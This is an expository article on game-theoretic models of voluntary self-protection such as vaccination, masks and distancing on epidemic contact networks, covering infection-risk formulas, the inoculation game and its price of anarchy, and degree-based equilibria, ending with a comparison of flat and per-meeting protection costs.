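# Self-protection games on contact networks when infection status is hidden

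## How an epidemic on a network becomes a game

Self-protection games on contact networks are mathematical models of how people decide whether to protect themselves during an outbreak when they don't know who around them is infected. Self-protection covers any step that lowers a person's own risk of infection but requires money, effort or less time with others, such as getting vaccinated, wearing a mask or meeting fewer people. The choice is a game in the technical sense because each person's risk depends on what other people do. An office worker whose colleagues are all vaccinated has less reason to get the vaccine than one whose colleagues have refused it. Researchers use these models to predict how many people will protect themselves when nobody compels them, and how far the result falls short of what would be best for everyone.

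### From average risk to particular contacts

Most epidemic models sort people by their state of health. In a susceptible-infected-susceptible (SIS) model, people who recover can catch the infection again, which suits the common cold. In a susceptible-infected-recovered (SIR) model they are immune afterwards, as with measles. Prevalence is the share of the population infected at a given time. In the simplest SIS model that Huang and Zhu (2021), in *Game-Theoretic Frameworks for Epidemic Spreading and Human Decision-making*, review, prevalence I changes at the rate

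dI/dt = aSI − δI

where S is the susceptible share, a is the infection rate and δ is the recovery rate. The product SI is correct only if everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Modellers call this simplification the mean-field assumption: everyone faces an average risk set by the whole population, not by particular contacts.

A mean-field game can use that assumption. It has so many players that each responds only to the population's average behaviour. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) gives a simple example in which each person chooses between complete social distancing and a high level of socialising. A susceptible person's chance of infection depends only on that choice and the infected share of the population, and rises with both. Two people who socialise equally therefore run the same risk, even if one of them lives with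 three sick relatives.

A contact network removes this oddity. It is a graph whose nodes are people and whose links are the contacts through which infection can pass. A person's degree is their number of contacts. The simulations in *Localized risk perception triggers early behavioral adaptations in epidemics on networks* (2025), for instance, begin with one infected person in a population of 500, where people have 25 contacts on average. At every time step, the infection crosses each link from an infected to a susceptible person with a fixed probability, and people judge their danger by their immediate neighbours.

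The structure of the network affects whether an infection persists even before anyone makes a decision. Huang and Zhu compare the thresholds of several SIS models, meaning the value of a/δ above which an infection persists. If everyone has k contacts, the threshold is 1/k. If degrees vary and the model groups people by degree, the threshold is the mean degree divided by the mean of the squared degrees. For example, when everyone has 10 contacts, the threshold is 0.1. When half the people have 2 contacts and the other half have 18, the mean is still 10, but the threshold drops to 10/164, or about 0.06. An infection with a/δ between these two thresholds would persist only in the second population.

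Chang, Piraveenan and colleagues (2019), in *Game Theoretic Modelling of Infectious Disease Dynamics and Intervention Methods*, point out that this realism requires constructing a suitable network that includes each individual's connections. Their review deals mainly with networks that stay fixed during the epidemic, a simplification they consider possible only when the infection spreads much faster than people change their contacts.

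### What protection is worth

A player compares the cost of protection with what it saves. Write c for the cost, L for the loss from an infection, and r₀ and r₁ for the probability of infection without and with protection. Self-protection pays when

c < L × (r₀ − r₁).

Ntais and Talias (2026), in *Free Riding in Healthcare Through a Game-Theoretic Lens*, give a rule of this kind for vaccination. They count any altruistic satisfaction as part of the benefit and let the risk of infection depend on vaccination coverage in the whole population. On a network, a player catches the infection from her own contacts, so coverage in the whole population is not enough to determine her risk.

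Suppose she has m contacts during some period. Each is infected with probability p, and an infected contact transmits the infection with probability β. A given contact therefore infects her with probability βp and fails to do so with probability 1 − βp. She stays healthy only if all m contacts fail to infect her, which has probability (1 − βp)^m. Hence

risk of infection = 1 − (1 − βp)^m.

With 10 contacts, a 5% chance that each is infected and a 20% chance of transmission, βp is 0.01 and the risk is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. Adding up ten risks of 1% would give 10%. The difference is small because two contacts seldom infect the same person, but it grows with the number of contacts. With 50 contacts, the risk is 39.5%, while adding would give 50%.

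Lagos, Kordonis and Papavassilopoulos (2020), in *Games of Social Distancing during an Epidemic*, use the same expression, written as (1 − b)^m, in the payoff of a player who meets m willing neighbours. Here b combines the transmission probability with the population-wide shares of ill and recovered people. Yang, Duvall and colleagues (2013), in *Modeling health impact of global health programs implemented by Population Services International*, apply a formula of the same form to HIV, assuming that people choose partners at random. They estimate a person's risk with and without a product such as a condom and convert the difference into healthy years of life saved, which is another form of the right-hand side of the decision rule.

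Multiplying the m terms is valid only if one contact's infection carries no information about another's, and transmission from one contact does not change the probability of transmission from another. Real contacts often violate the first condition because they infect each other. In an extreme case, the ten contacts form a single household that is either wholly infected, with probability 5%, or wholly healthy. Each contact is still infected with probability 5%, but the player's risk is now 0.05 × (1 − 0.8^10), or about 4.5%, less than half the earlier figure. Lagos and colleagues state that their players ignore such correlations. Huang and Zhu report that, for the SIS process on a network, treating neighbours' infections as independent gives upper bounds on the true probabilities, so the error is in the same direction as in the household example.

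Prevalence is also a poor estimate of p when degrees vary, because a link is more likely to lead to someone with many links. In the earlier population, where half the people have 2 contacts and the rest have 18, prevalence is 5% if 2% of the first half and 8% of the second are infected. But if people link without regard to degree, nine in ten links lead to a person with 18 contacts, and the chance that a given contact is infected is 7.4%. A player with 10 contacts then has a risk of 13.9%, compared with 9.6% when calculated from prevalence alone.

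All these figures are for a player who cannot tell which contacts are infected. If she could tell, then with the original numbers (ten contacts, p = 5%, β = 20%), she would find no infected contacts about 60% of the time, and her risk would be 0%. About 32% of the time she would find exactly one, and her risk would be 20%. With two, it would be 36%. Her risk would never be 9.6%, which is the average over all possible numbers of infected contacts.

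People make different choices about protection when they can't see who is infected. Suppose an infection costs 100 units and protection is complete. If infection is hidden, protection is worth 9.6 units to everyone with ten such contacts. At a price of 5 they all buy it, including the 60% who have no infected contact and don't need it. At a price of 15 nobody buys it, although it would be worth 20 units or more to the other 40%. Hidden infection can therefore lead to too much protection or too little, depending on the price. Lagos and colleagues based a game of daily meetings on this contrast between seeing neighbours' health and knowing only the statistics.

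### Four things a player may not know

Players have incomplete information when they do not know something that affects payoffs, and a player's belief is the probability they assign to each possibility. According to Huang and Zhu, many studies assume that every player has perfect information, including everyone's health and the whole network, even though testing is slow and patchy and such knowledge is hard or impossible to get. Models can drop that assumption in quite different ways.

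Before an outbreak, people may not know where infection will start. A person three links away from the first case is in danger only if the people in between are unprotected, so she has to consider both where infection might start and who has protected themselves. The inoculation game isolates the uncertainty about the starting point by having players on a known network decide whether to protect themselves before an infection begins at a random node.

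Once infection is circulating, a player may not know whether particular neighbours are infected. The p in the risk formula is the probability the player assigns to a neighbour being infected. Huang and Zhu distinguish statistical information, such as case counts and deaths, from local information about people close by. A case count gives a player the same p for every contact, while news that a friend has tested positive raises p for that friend and the friend's flatmates.

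People may also be unsure whether they are infected themselves. Protection against catching a disease is useless to someone who already has it or has recovered and is immune. If the player in the example thinks there is a 30% chance that she is infected or immune, protection is worth 6.7 units to her instead of 9.6, and she stops buying it at a price of 8. *Partial health status observability and time horizon uncertainty* (2026) models something similar with a mean-field game. It replaces the separate susceptible and recovered groups with a continuous range of uninfected people, ordered by a number between 0 and 1 that can represent their confidence in their own immunity. People's uncertainty about their own status also affects others, because someone who knows she is infected no longer has a selfish reason to be cautious.

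Finally, players may not know how the rest of the network is linked. Galeotti, Goyal and colleagues (2006) observe in *Network Games* that people deciding on a vaccine may foresee roughly how many others they will meet, but not whom. Such a player knows her own degree and needs a belief about her contacts' degrees. Even with an accurate case count, she could misjudge her risk because, as explained above, well-connected contacts are more often infected.

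### Equilibrium, and what players do to one another

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. Universal voluntary vaccination is usually not an equilibrium. As *Optimal H1N1 vaccination strategies based on self-interest versus group interest* explains, when everyone else is vaccinated, a person who declines the vaccine is still protected by other people's immunity (herd immunity) and avoids the vaccine's cost and side effects. In that model, an equilibrium in which only some people in an age group vaccinate requires vaccinating and not vaccinating to have equal payoffs, because otherwise people would switch to the better option.

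In a mean-field game, behaviour also shapes the epidemic, so the two must be consistent at equilibrium. *Behavioral patterns and mean-field games in epidemiological models* (2025) defines equilibrium as a pattern of contact rates and a course of the epidemic such that the contact rates generate that epidemic and no individual facing it can gain by choosing a different rate.

A Bayesian Nash equilibrium extends Nash equilibrium to games with incomplete information. Each player follows a rule that maps what they know to what they do, and no player can raise their expected payoff, given their private information and beliefs, by departing from that rule. The rule "wear a mask if you have more than eight contacts" is such an equilibrium if, when everyone else follows it, people with nine contacts expect to gain from wearing a mask and people with eight do not.

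For either kind of equilibrium, the modeller must decide how far ahead players look. A myopic player weighs only the current period's payoff, so she may go to a party tonight without considering how an infection next month would affect her. Huang and Zhu note that computing an equilibrium over a whole epidemic becomes prohibitively hard as the number of people or periods grows. Modellers often assume myopia for convenience, so a prediction of reckless behaviour may be a result of that assumption.

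An externality is an effect of one person's choice on others that the person does not take into account. For example, someone who skips a vaccine may infect a grandparent, who may infect a neighbour. Under Ntais and Talias's definition, a person free rides when vaccination costs more than its private benefit but less than its private and external benefits combined. In the running example, protection at a price of 15 brings the buyer only 9.6 units. If it also spared her contacts 8 units of expected loss, the total benefit of 17.6 would exceed the price, but she would still not buy it.

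Externalities are effects on other people's welfare. Separately, other people's choices can raise or lower one's own incentive to take protection. Protection choices are strategic substitutes when more protection by others makes one's own less worthwhile. Galeotti and colleagues define this formally as the gain from moving to a higher action shrinking as neighbours' actions rise. For example, if vaccination by others cuts p from 5% to 2%, the player's risk falls from 9.6% to 3.9%, and complete protection loses more than half its value to her.

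With strategic complements, by contrast, more protection by others makes one's own more worthwhile. This can happen when protection blocks only one route of infection. Suppose a man can avoid an infected colleague who would otherwise infect him with probability 20%. If a careless housemate will infect him with probability 80% anyway, avoiding the colleague lowers his total risk by only 4 percentage points. If the housemate becomes careful and that 80% falls to 10%, avoiding the colleague lowers his total risk by 18 points. A vaccine that works against every source does not have this property, so the type of protection can determine whether people's choices are strategic substitutes or complements.

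### Where the models came from

Economic epidemiology, which treats precaution as a choice people make in response to risk, developed in the early 1990s during the HIV/AIDS epidemic. Many of its games came from work on vaccination. *Disease Control through Voluntary Vaccination Decisions Based on the Smoothed Best Response* mentions Fine and Clarkson, who studied how well-informed individuals would decide about a vaccine, and Bauch and Earn, who modelled parents avoiding childhood vaccines for fear of side effects. Some proposals for US smallpox policy called for voluntary mass vaccination against bioterrorism. In *Group interest versus self-interest in smallpox vaccination policy*, Bauch, Galvani and Earn (2003) warned that self-interested decisions might not produce the best level of herd immunity for the population. Early models mostly described average people in a well-mixed population.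 Perisic and Bauch later studied vaccination behaviour on contact networks, and by 2019 Chang and colleagues described network models as the recent trend. Players in these models typically imitate others instead of working out their own best choice.

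## One-time protection on a known network

Aspnes, Chang and Yampolskiy (2005) introduced the inoculation game in *Inoculation Strategies for Victims of Viruses*, with computer viruses in mind. Each of n players occupies one node of a contact network that everyone can see. They all decide once, at the same time, whether to buy complete protection at a cost of C. An infection then starts at a uniformly random node. If the player there has protection, the outbreak ends. If not, it infects her and everyone connected to her by a path of unprotected players, and each of them loses L. Nobody has private information about the starting point, so an ordinary Nash equilibrium in expected costs is enough.

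### The equilibrium test

Take the protected players out of the network. The rest fall into components, which are groups whose members can all reach one another through unprotected players. Someone in a component of k people catches the infection exactly when it starts inside that component, which happens with probability k/n. Staying unprotected therefore costs her kL/n on average, against C for protection. She prefers to stay unprotected when

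k < t, where t = Cn/L.

Correlation between contacts complicated the earlier risk formula, but it isn't a problem here because the members of a component either all catch the infection or all escape it.

A set of choices is an equilibrium if no component has more than t members and every protected player would be in a component of at least t members if she gave up her protection.

A pure equilibrium, in which nobody randomises, always exists. Oren, Schapira and Tennenholtz (2013) give a short proof in *Pay or Play*. It starts with everyone protected and lets players drop protection one at a time, whenever this would put them in a component smaller than t. A player who does so raises the risk of everyone in her new component, but that component is still smaller than t, so its members still have no reason to protect themselves. When nobody else can drop protection this way, both conditions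 hold. The proof requires all players to have the same C and L, and so the same t.

Aspnes and colleagues proved the stronger result that, from any starting point, players reach an equilibrium within 2n switches if dissatisfied players switch one at a time. Their proof uses a score equal to the number of players in components larger than t minus the number in components of at most t. A player who buys protection leaves a component larger than t, and a player who drops it joins one of at most t. Each switch therefore lowers the score by at least 1, and the score always lies between −n and n.

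A planner minimising total cost would use a stricter test. Together, the k members of a component expect to lose k²L/n. Adding the k-th member raises this sum by (2k − 1)L/n, but she counts only her own share, kL/n. The other members bear the remaining (k − 1)L/n as an externality. The planner therefore stops adding members at about half the size that selfish players tolerate. Aspnes and colleagues showed that no component in an optimal arrangement exceeds (t + 1)/2 members, or one member if that is larger.

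### A star that costs 109 or 1,000

In a star of 100 players, the player at the centre is connected to the other 99, the leaves, who have no other contacts. If C = 10 and L = 100, then t = 10. Since L/n is 1, an unprotected player's expected loss equals the size of her component.

Suppose only the centre buys protection. It pays 10, and each of the 99 leaves is alone in its component and loses 1 on average, for a total of 109. Nobody wants to switch, because without protection the centre would be in a component of 100 and lose 100, and a leaf would pay 10 to save 1. Meier, Pignolet and colleagues (2011), in *On the Windfall and Price of Friendship*, show that no other arrangement on a star has a lower total.

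Now suppose the centre and nine leaves are unprotected and the other 90 leaves buy protection. The ten unprotected players form one component and lose 10 each, or 100 in all. The protected leaves pay 900, which brings the total to 1,000. Again nobody gains by switching. An unprotected player would pay 10 to avoid an expected loss of 10, while a protected leaf that dropped its protection would join a component of 11 and lose 11.

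A third equilibrium has eight unprotected leaves instead of nine, at a total cost of 991. The centre loses 9 there, and protection would cost it 10. If it protected itself, it would be worse off by 1, but the eight exposed leaves would immediately save 8 each, and the other 91 could then drop their protection and save 9 each.

The price of anarchy in this game is the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by that of the optimum. Here it is 1,000/109, or about 9.2. With 1,000 players and the same C and L, the worst equilibrium costs 10,000 and the optimum 109.9, so the ratio rises to 91.

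All three outcomes are equilibria, and the order in which players act can determine which one they reach. Suppose nobody has protection at first and players reconsider one at a time in random order. If the centre's turn comes among the first 90, its component still has more than ten members, so it buys protection. Leaves that have already bought protection later drop it, and the total cost falls to 109. If the centre's turn comes among the last ten, 90 leaves have already protected themselves and it has no reason to act. The players therefore reach the equilibrium with a total cost of 109 nine times in ten. The price of anarchy measures the worst equilibrium, which they reach one time in ten.

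The evidence for less orderly networks comes from simulation. In *Existence Theorems and Approximation Algorithms for Generalized Network Security Games*, Kumar, Rajaraman and colleagues simulated players who took turns improving their choices on two kinds of random network, one in which links depend on distance and one in which a few nodes have very many contacts. When infection could spread any number of steps through the network, the equilibria the players reached sometimes had a significantly higher cost than the optimum, even in small networks.

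Players who imitate their neighbours can do worse than in any equilibrium. *The Evolutionary Price of Anarchy* (Chatterjee, Schmid and Schmid, 2019) studies players who see only their neighbours' choices and costs. In one version, a random player compares herself with a random neighbour, and the better the neighbour has done, the more likely she is to copy that neighbour. Players also occasionally change strategy at random. The long-run average cost could be well above that of the worst equilibrium, and equilibria were not always the most frequent states. The star network suggests why. In its low-cost equilibrium, the centre has a cost of 10 and sees only leaves with a cost of 1. If the centre copies a leaf, all 100 players are exposed and each expects to lose 100.

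### How the price of anarchy depends on the network

Aspnes and colleagues proved that the price of anarchy can grow in proportion to n, but no faster. The star reaches this rate because protecting the person at its center separates everyone else. Protecting one person can't do this in a large network where each person's number of contacts is limited. DiCicco, Poskanzer and Reichman (2023), in *Inoculation strategies for bounded degree graphs*, proved that if nobody has more than Δ contacts, the price of anarchy grows at most in proportion to √(nΔ).

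The proof compares a ceiling on equilibrium cost with a floor under the optimum. To keep the algebra short, let C = L = 1. No equilibrium costs more than n, because nobody can lose more than 1. For the optimum, suppose g players buy protection. Each of them touches at most Δ components, so there are at most gΔ components, and expected losses are lowest when these are equal in size. The total cost is then at least roughly

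g + n/(gΔ).

This is smallest when g = √(n/Δ), where it equals 2√(n/Δ). Dividing n by this minimum gives the bound √(nΔ)/2. With 10,000 people and at most 10 contacts each, the price of anarchy is therefore below 160, whereas for a star of 10,000 with C = L it is about 5,000. DiCicco and colleagues constructed networks that match the bound up to a constant factor, so no general bound based only on n and Δ can grow more slowly.

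The ratio shrinks because limiting contacts raises the optimal cost. The upper bound on equilibrium cost is the same with or without the limit, so the smaller ratio does not mean that limiting contacts lowers the cost of selfish behaviour.

The shape of the network matters beyond its maximum degree, as these results from DiCicco and colleagues and Meier and colleagues show.

| Network | Price of anarchy (ratio of costs) as n grows |
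|---|---|
| Star | grows in proportion to n |
| Tree (no closed loops) | grows at least in proportion to √n |
| Two-dimensional grid | grows in proportion to the cube root of n |
| Random network averaging more than one contact each | stays below a constant |
| Complete network (everyone linked to everyone) | at most 4/3 |

The growth rates for trees and grids assume that protection costs at least as much as infection, so no selfish player has a reason to buy it. The values at the bottom of the table are low because even an ideal plan for a well-connected population must protect a large share of people or let many fall ill. In a complete network of 100 players with C = 10 and L = 100, the worst equilibrium costs 1,000, the same as in the star, but the best possible plan still costs 975.

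Lowering the cost of protection, C, only partly reduces the inefficiency. If C falls from 10 to 5 in the star of 100, the worst equilibrium costs 500 instead of 1,000, but the price of anarchy is still as high as 4.8. DiCicco and colleagues proved that for stars, and for networks in which every position is equivalent, the price of anarchy keeps growing at the same rate as long as C stays a fixed fraction of L.

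### Friends and shared costs

Meier and colleagues model players who care about their contacts by adding to each player's own cost a fraction F, between 0 and 1, of each neighbour's cost. They define the windfall of friendship as the cost of the worst equilibrium among selfish players divided by the cost of the worst equilibrium among friends. This ratio is never below 1, so caring about friends cannot make the worst equilibrium worse.

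In the star, very little concern for friends is enough to eliminate the two more costly equilibria. In the equilibrium with a total cost of 991, protection would raise the centre's cost by 1 but lower the combined cost of its eight exposed leaves by 64. The centre will therefore protect itself if it gives a friend's cost more than 1/64 of the weight of its own. The equilibrium with a total cost of 1,000 disappears at any positive F, because its unprotected leaves were indifferent between protection and exposure and now choose protection to reduce the centre's risk. Only the outcome with a total cost of 109 remains, and the windfall is 9.2.

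More concern is not always better, as Meier and colleagues prove with a star in which protection is cheaper. With 100 players, L = 100 and C = 3.25, the total cost in the worst equilibrium is about 324 for selfish players, 102 when F is 1/8, and 322 when F is 3/4. At F = 1/8, two leaves would stay exposed if the centre were exposed, so the centre buys protection out of concern for both. At F = 3/4, one of those leaves protects itself for the centre's sake, and the centre's concern for its one remaining exposed friend is not enough to make it buy protection. The reversal disappears in the star if players divide their concern among their friends, so that someone with many friends cares less about each.

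In the simulations on networks with mostly local links and some long-range ones, average costs fell steadily as F rose. Friends often bought no more protection than selfish players, but those who bought it were in more useful positions in the network. Friends also took more than twice as long as selfish players to reach an equilibrium.

Oren and colleagues show that selfish players cannot escape a bad pure equilibrium by agreeing to switch together, because no group can change its choices in a way that makes every member better off. In the equilibrium with a total cost of 991, any useful agreement has to include the centre, which would lose 1. This equilibrium is even Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody can gain unless someone else loses, although its cost is nine times the optimum. Oren and colleagues also prove that every inoculation game has a Pareto-efficient equilibrium, but this example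 shows that the guarantee is weak.

The leaves could solve the problem by paying the centre slightly more than 1. Collins (2011), in *Cost Sharing in the Aspnes Inoculation Model*, lets every player make such payments towards anyone's protection. He analyses a cycle, in which each player has two neighbours. Take 10,000 players with C = 1 and L = 4, so that t = 2,500. Without payments, even the cheapest pure equilibrium costs about 5,700, with seven people protected. With payments, one equilibrium protects every fiftieth player, and the 50 people nearest to each protected player pay 0.02 apiece. This equilibrium costs about 392, which is the optimum.

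That equilibrium is delicate because each player is indifferent between contributing and withholding. If a player withholds her 0.02, one position goes unprotected and two components of 49 merge into one of 99, which raises her expected loss by exactly 0.02. Collins notes that protecting slightly fewer people makes withholding strictly unprofitable. Contributors still have to agree on which positions to pay for, and bad equilibria may exist alongside the good one.

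### Players who choose their links

So far the network has been fixed, but people can also protect themselves by having fewer contacts. *Optimal Welfare in Noncooperative Network Formation under Attack* (Doubez, Lenzner and Wunderlich, 2025) analyses a game in which players buy links as well as immunisation. An attacker then infects one node, and the infection destroys every unprotected player it can reach. A survivor's payoff is the number of survivors she can still reach, including herself, minus what she spent. If all n players could reach one another at no cost, their total payoff would be n².

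Total payoff provably falls short of n² by at most an amount proportional to n in every equilibrium with at least one link and one immunised player. Earlier work had allowed a shortfall proportional to n^(5/3). The newer bound holds whether the attacker strikes an unprotected node at random, destroys as many nodes as possible, or tries to minimise the survivors' total payoff. The shortfall is of the same order when there is no attacker.

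This result is far more favorable than the one for the star, but the two measure different things. Doubez and colleagues point out that the n² term arises because they count each reachable player as a benefit, and that it would disappear if they counted only costs. Their theorem also leaves out the empty network, where total payoff is at most proportional to n. That network is an equilibrium whenever a link costs more than 1, since a link to an isolated player adds only 1 to one's reach. The payoff counts a distant connection as much as a near one, which suits communication networks better than epidemics, where people mostly value the contacts they meet.

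### What is hard to compute

Finding some equilibrium of the inoculation game is easy. If players switch one at a time, each lowering their own cost, they reach one within 2n switches. Aspnes and colleagues proved that finding the cheapest or the most expensive equilibrium is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance in time that grows only polynomially with its size. For example, if t = 1.5, two exposed neighbours would form a component too large for an equilibrium, so at least one person on every link must buy protection. The cheapest equilibrium then protects the smallest group of people that touches every link, and finding that group is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard.

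Finding the planner's optimum is NP-hard too. Aspnes and colleagues gave an efficient method that comes within a factor proportional to log² n of the lowest cost, and Kumar and colleagues improved the factor to log n. The hardness is mainly an obstacle for a health authority choosing whom to protect, because players can reach an equilibrium without solving a hard problem.

Kumar and colleagues also let players have different costs and let infection be more likely to start at some nodes than at others. A pure equilibrium still exists if infection can travel any distance or can cross only one link. If the limit is two or more links, a pure equilibrium may not exist, and deciding whether one does is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check.

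*Equilibrium and Selfish Behavior in Network Contagion* (Zhang and Kapoor, 2025) gives a more recent hardness result for a related game. A continuum of players chooses among precautions such as masks or staying at home, and an SIR epidemic then runs its course. An equilibrium always exists, but finding one is PPAD-hard if the infection rates between groups that take different precautions can have any values. This means it is at least as hard as finding an equilibrium of an arbitrary two-player game, a problem with no known polynomial-time algorithm. The difficulty disappears if each precaution scales down contact with every group by the same factor. In that simpler version, the price of anarchy, here the optimum's total payoff divided by that of the worst equilibrium, is at most e^R₀/R₀, where R₀ is the transmission rate without precautions divided by the recovery rate. For R₀ = 2 the bound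 is 3.7, and Zhang and Kapoor's simulations indicate that the true ratio is lower.

### If transmission is uncertain

The inoculation game assumes that infection always crosses a link between two unprotected people. Few diseases spread that reliably, and several results depend on the assumption. Kumar and colleagues show that when infection can cross only one link from its source, the price of anarchy is at most Δ + 1, where Δ is the largest number of contacts any person has. If nobody has more than 10 contacts, the bound is 11, regardless of population size.

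DiCicco and colleagues instead start the infection at two nodes and require anyone else to have two infected neighbours to catch it. In a star, the price of anarchy then stays below a constant, because a leaf has only one neighbour and can't catch the infection from it. But when protection costs more than infection, the price of anarchy is again proportional to n in a network with two linked hubs, each connected to everyone else. Any two starting nodes can then infect the whole network, while protecting the two hubs would isolate everyone else.

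If each link in the star of 100 transmits infection with a probability of only 20%, and C = 10 and L = 100 as before, the only equilibrium left is the one where the centre alone buys protection, at a total cost of 109. When nobody buys protection, the centre expects to lose 1 from an infection that starts with it and 0.2 for each of its 99 leaves, or 20.8 in all, so it will pay 10 for protection if no leaf does. A leaf expects to lose only 5.1, because an infection from another leaf has to cross two links to reach it, so it won't pay 10 whatever the others do.

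The same holds for any transmission probability between about 9% and 90%. When transmission is certain, everyone in a component runs the same risk, so the centre has no more reason to buy protection than a leaf. When transmission is uncertain, the person with the most contacts runs the highest risk, and in a star, protecting that person also helps others most. Below about 9%, protection is too expensive even for the centre, so nobody buys it. At 5%, for example, the total cost is about 134, but a planner could reduce it to 109 by protecting the centre.

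## Players who know only how many contacts they have

Players in the inoculation game can see the whole contact network, so they can tell when one person's protection would split it into harmless pieces. Few people know that much during an outbreak, so economists also study games in which each player knows only her degree (her number of contacts) and the degree distribution (the share of the population with each number of contacts). She does not know who her contacts are or whether they are infected. In most of these models, she decides once whether to protect herself, before the infection spreads.

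### A belief about a stranger

Leduc and Momot (2017), in *Strategic Investment in Protection in Networked Systems*, analyse a game of this kind. A player can catch the infection from an outside source, such as livestock or insects, with probability e. She can also catch it from her contacts. If each contact is infected with probability p and transmits with probability β, an unprotected player with d contacts has

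risk of infection = 1 − (1 − e)(1 − βp)^d.

This is the earlier risk formula with an outside source added, but p now depends on how many people protect themselves, which in turn depends on p.

To form a belief about p, the player reasons about a typical contact. Since links lead more often to well-connected people, a contact has j contacts with probability j·f(j)/(mean degree), where f(j) is the share of the population with j contacts. Such a person could have caught the infection from any of her j − 1 other contacts. If protection is complete and a share u(j) of people with j contacts go without it, the belief is correct when

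p = Σ [j·f(j)/(mean degree)] × u(j) × [1 − (1 − e)(1 − βp)^(j−1)],

where the sum runs over all degrees j. In equilibrium, p satisfies this equation and nobody can gain by changing their choice given p. Leduc and Momot prove that such an equilibrium always exists.

Suppose half the population has 2 contacts and the other half has 20, so that 10 in 11 links lead to someone with 20. Let e be 1% and β be 20%. An infection costs 1,000 and complete protection costs 200. If nobody bought protection, p, the share of contacts who are infected, would be 91%. Even a person with 2 contacts would face a 34% risk of infection and would pay 200 for protection. If everyone with 20 contacts bought protection, p would fall to about 0.1%, and any one of them could drop it and face a risk of only 1.4%.

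The equilibrium lies in between. About 71% of the people with 20 contacts buy protection, and nobody with 2 contacts does. The people with 20 contacts who stay unprotected have an infection risk of exactly 20%, so they expect to lose 200 and are indifferent between buying protection and going without. A person with 2 contacts has a risk of 3%. Protection would be worth 336 to her if nobody else bought it, but it is worth only 31 when others do, so she free rides on their protection.

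The calculation assumes that a player's contacts are infected independently of one another. Leduc and Momot consider this reasonable for large or sparse networks and less reasonable for small or dense ones. They expect their results about who protects themselves to hold, at least approximately, as long as risk still rises with the number of contacts.

### What the protection covers

Leduc and Momot prove that the pattern in this example holds whenever protection removes a fixed fraction of a person's total risk. There is only one equilibrium, and it has a threshold number of contacts. People with more contacts than the threshold buy protection, people with fewer do not, and among those exactly at it, some may buy protection while others do not. The same holds for protection that works only against infection from contacts, such as a condom, which prevents infection by a partner but not by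 a contaminated syringe in a hospital.

The order reverses when protection works only against the outside source. Leduc and Momot reserve the term "self protection" for this narrow case, and their main example is an airport that screens the luggage checked in there but not the luggage arriving on connecting flights. A farm worker whose gloves protect him from sick animals, but not from sick colleagues, is in a similar position. The gloves help only if no colleague infects him anyway, so with a loss of L from infection they are worth

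L × e × (1 − βp)^d.

The value of the gloves falls as d, the worker's number of colleagues, rises. Suppose L is 1,000, the animals infect a worker with probability 30%, and each colleague infects him with probability 5%. The gloves are then worth 271 to a worker with 2 colleagues and 108 to one with 20. At a price of 200, only the worker with 2 colleagues buys them.

Choices are now strategic complements, because the gloves are more useful when colleagues are more careful. Several equilibria can exist, and Leduc and Momot prove that everybody is at least as well off in one with more protection as in one with less. A population in the worse equilibrium has therefore failed to coordinate. Even in the better one, the people who go unprotected are those with the most contacts, who can infect the most others.

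If the disease becomes more infectious, more people protect themselves when protection works against infection from contacts, but not enough to bring the risk per contact back down to its previous level. Fewer people choose protection that works only against the outside source, because their contacts are more likely to infect them anyway.

### Strong and weak protection

Lelarge and Bolot (2008), in *A Local Mean Field Analysis of Security Investments in Networks*, drew a similar distinction for computer viruses. Strong protection prevents all infection, while weak protection lowers the chance of direct infection from outside but leaves transmission between contacts unchanged. Their players know even less than Leduc and Momot's, since they judge their risk by averaging over all degrees without using their own.

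Take a random network in which people have four contacts on average and an infected contact transmits with probability 20%. The direct risk is 10%, and either kind of protection removes it completely. Infection costs 1,000. With weak protection at a price of 90, two equilibria exist:

- If nobody buys it, 28% of people become infected. A buyer would save only about 80, because her contacts might infect her anyway, so nobody wants to buy.
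- If everybody buys it, nobody becomes infected. Someone who dropped her protection would face the full direct risk and lose 100 on average, so everybody keeps paying 90.

The average cost is 281 in the bad equilibrium and 90 in the good one. Lelarge and Bolot show that universal protection is optimal whenever both equilibria exist, so the price of anarchy is 281/90, or about 3.1.

Strong protection at the same price avoids the coordination failure. The direct risk alone carries an expected loss of 100, so everybody buys protection. At a price of 200, however, people free ride. Only 26% buy strong protection, which leaves the others with a 20% risk of infection. Buyers pay 200 and everyone else expects to lose 200, so the average cost is the same as if everybody had bought it. A planner would protect about 58% of the population and lower the average cost to 176. The price of anarchy is therefore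 1.14, much lower than in the coordination failure.

Many real measures lie between these extremes. A mask reduces transmission without eliminating it. Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, counts all such partial measures as weak protection and finds that the incentive to buy them can first rise and then fall as more people do so. In one of his examples, people have ten contacts on average, and protection cuts the chance of transmission from 50% to 10% and removes a direct risk of 1%. If infection costs 1,000, protection is worth about

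- 364 when nobody else has it,
- 448 when half the population has it,
- 532 when 90% have it,
- 10 when everybody else has it.

At a price of 420, nobody wants to be the first to buy protection. If a campaign persuaded more than about 37% of people to buy it, others would follow until about 97% were protected, and the rest would free ride. Lelarge calls this a critical mass problem and derives conditions for it when people differ in how much they would lose. He also proves that, at any price, a planner would protect more people than would buy protection in equilibrium, whether or not there is a critical mass.

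Lelarge and Bolot found that improving a protective technology can make fewer people adopt it. When the technology is poor, many people must use it to keep infection down. As it improves, some of them can stop and rely on the rest.

Partial protection also complicates Leduc and Momot's threshold. They assume that imperfect protection removes the same fraction of everybody's total risk. But a mask that lowers the risk from each contact from 5% to 1% removes a smaller fraction for people with more contacts, because enough contacts will eventually infect even a wearer. If infection means a loss of 1,000, the mask is worth 78 to a person with 2 contacts, 459 to a person with 20, 360 to a person with 100 and 134 to a person with 200. At a price of 200, the people with 2 and 200 contacts go without it, and the other two buy it.

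### A flat price and a price per meeting

So far we have assumed that everyone gives up the same amount to protect themselves. This suits a vaccine, but people who protect themselves by staying at home give up more if they have more contacts. This difference reverses the prediction about who protects themselves.

Suppose that each active contact infects a person with probability 5% and that infection costs 1,000. Someone with 2 contacts has a risk of 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, and expects to lose 97.5. Someone with 20 contacts has a risk of 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64.15%, and expects to lose about 641.5. Either person can get complete protection by paying 200 or by giving up every meeting, each of which is worth 40.

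| | 2 contacts | 20 contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without protection | 97.5 | 641.5 |
| Flat price of protection | 200 | 200 |
| Choice if only the flat price is available | go unprotected | protect |
| Value of all meetings | 80 | 800 |
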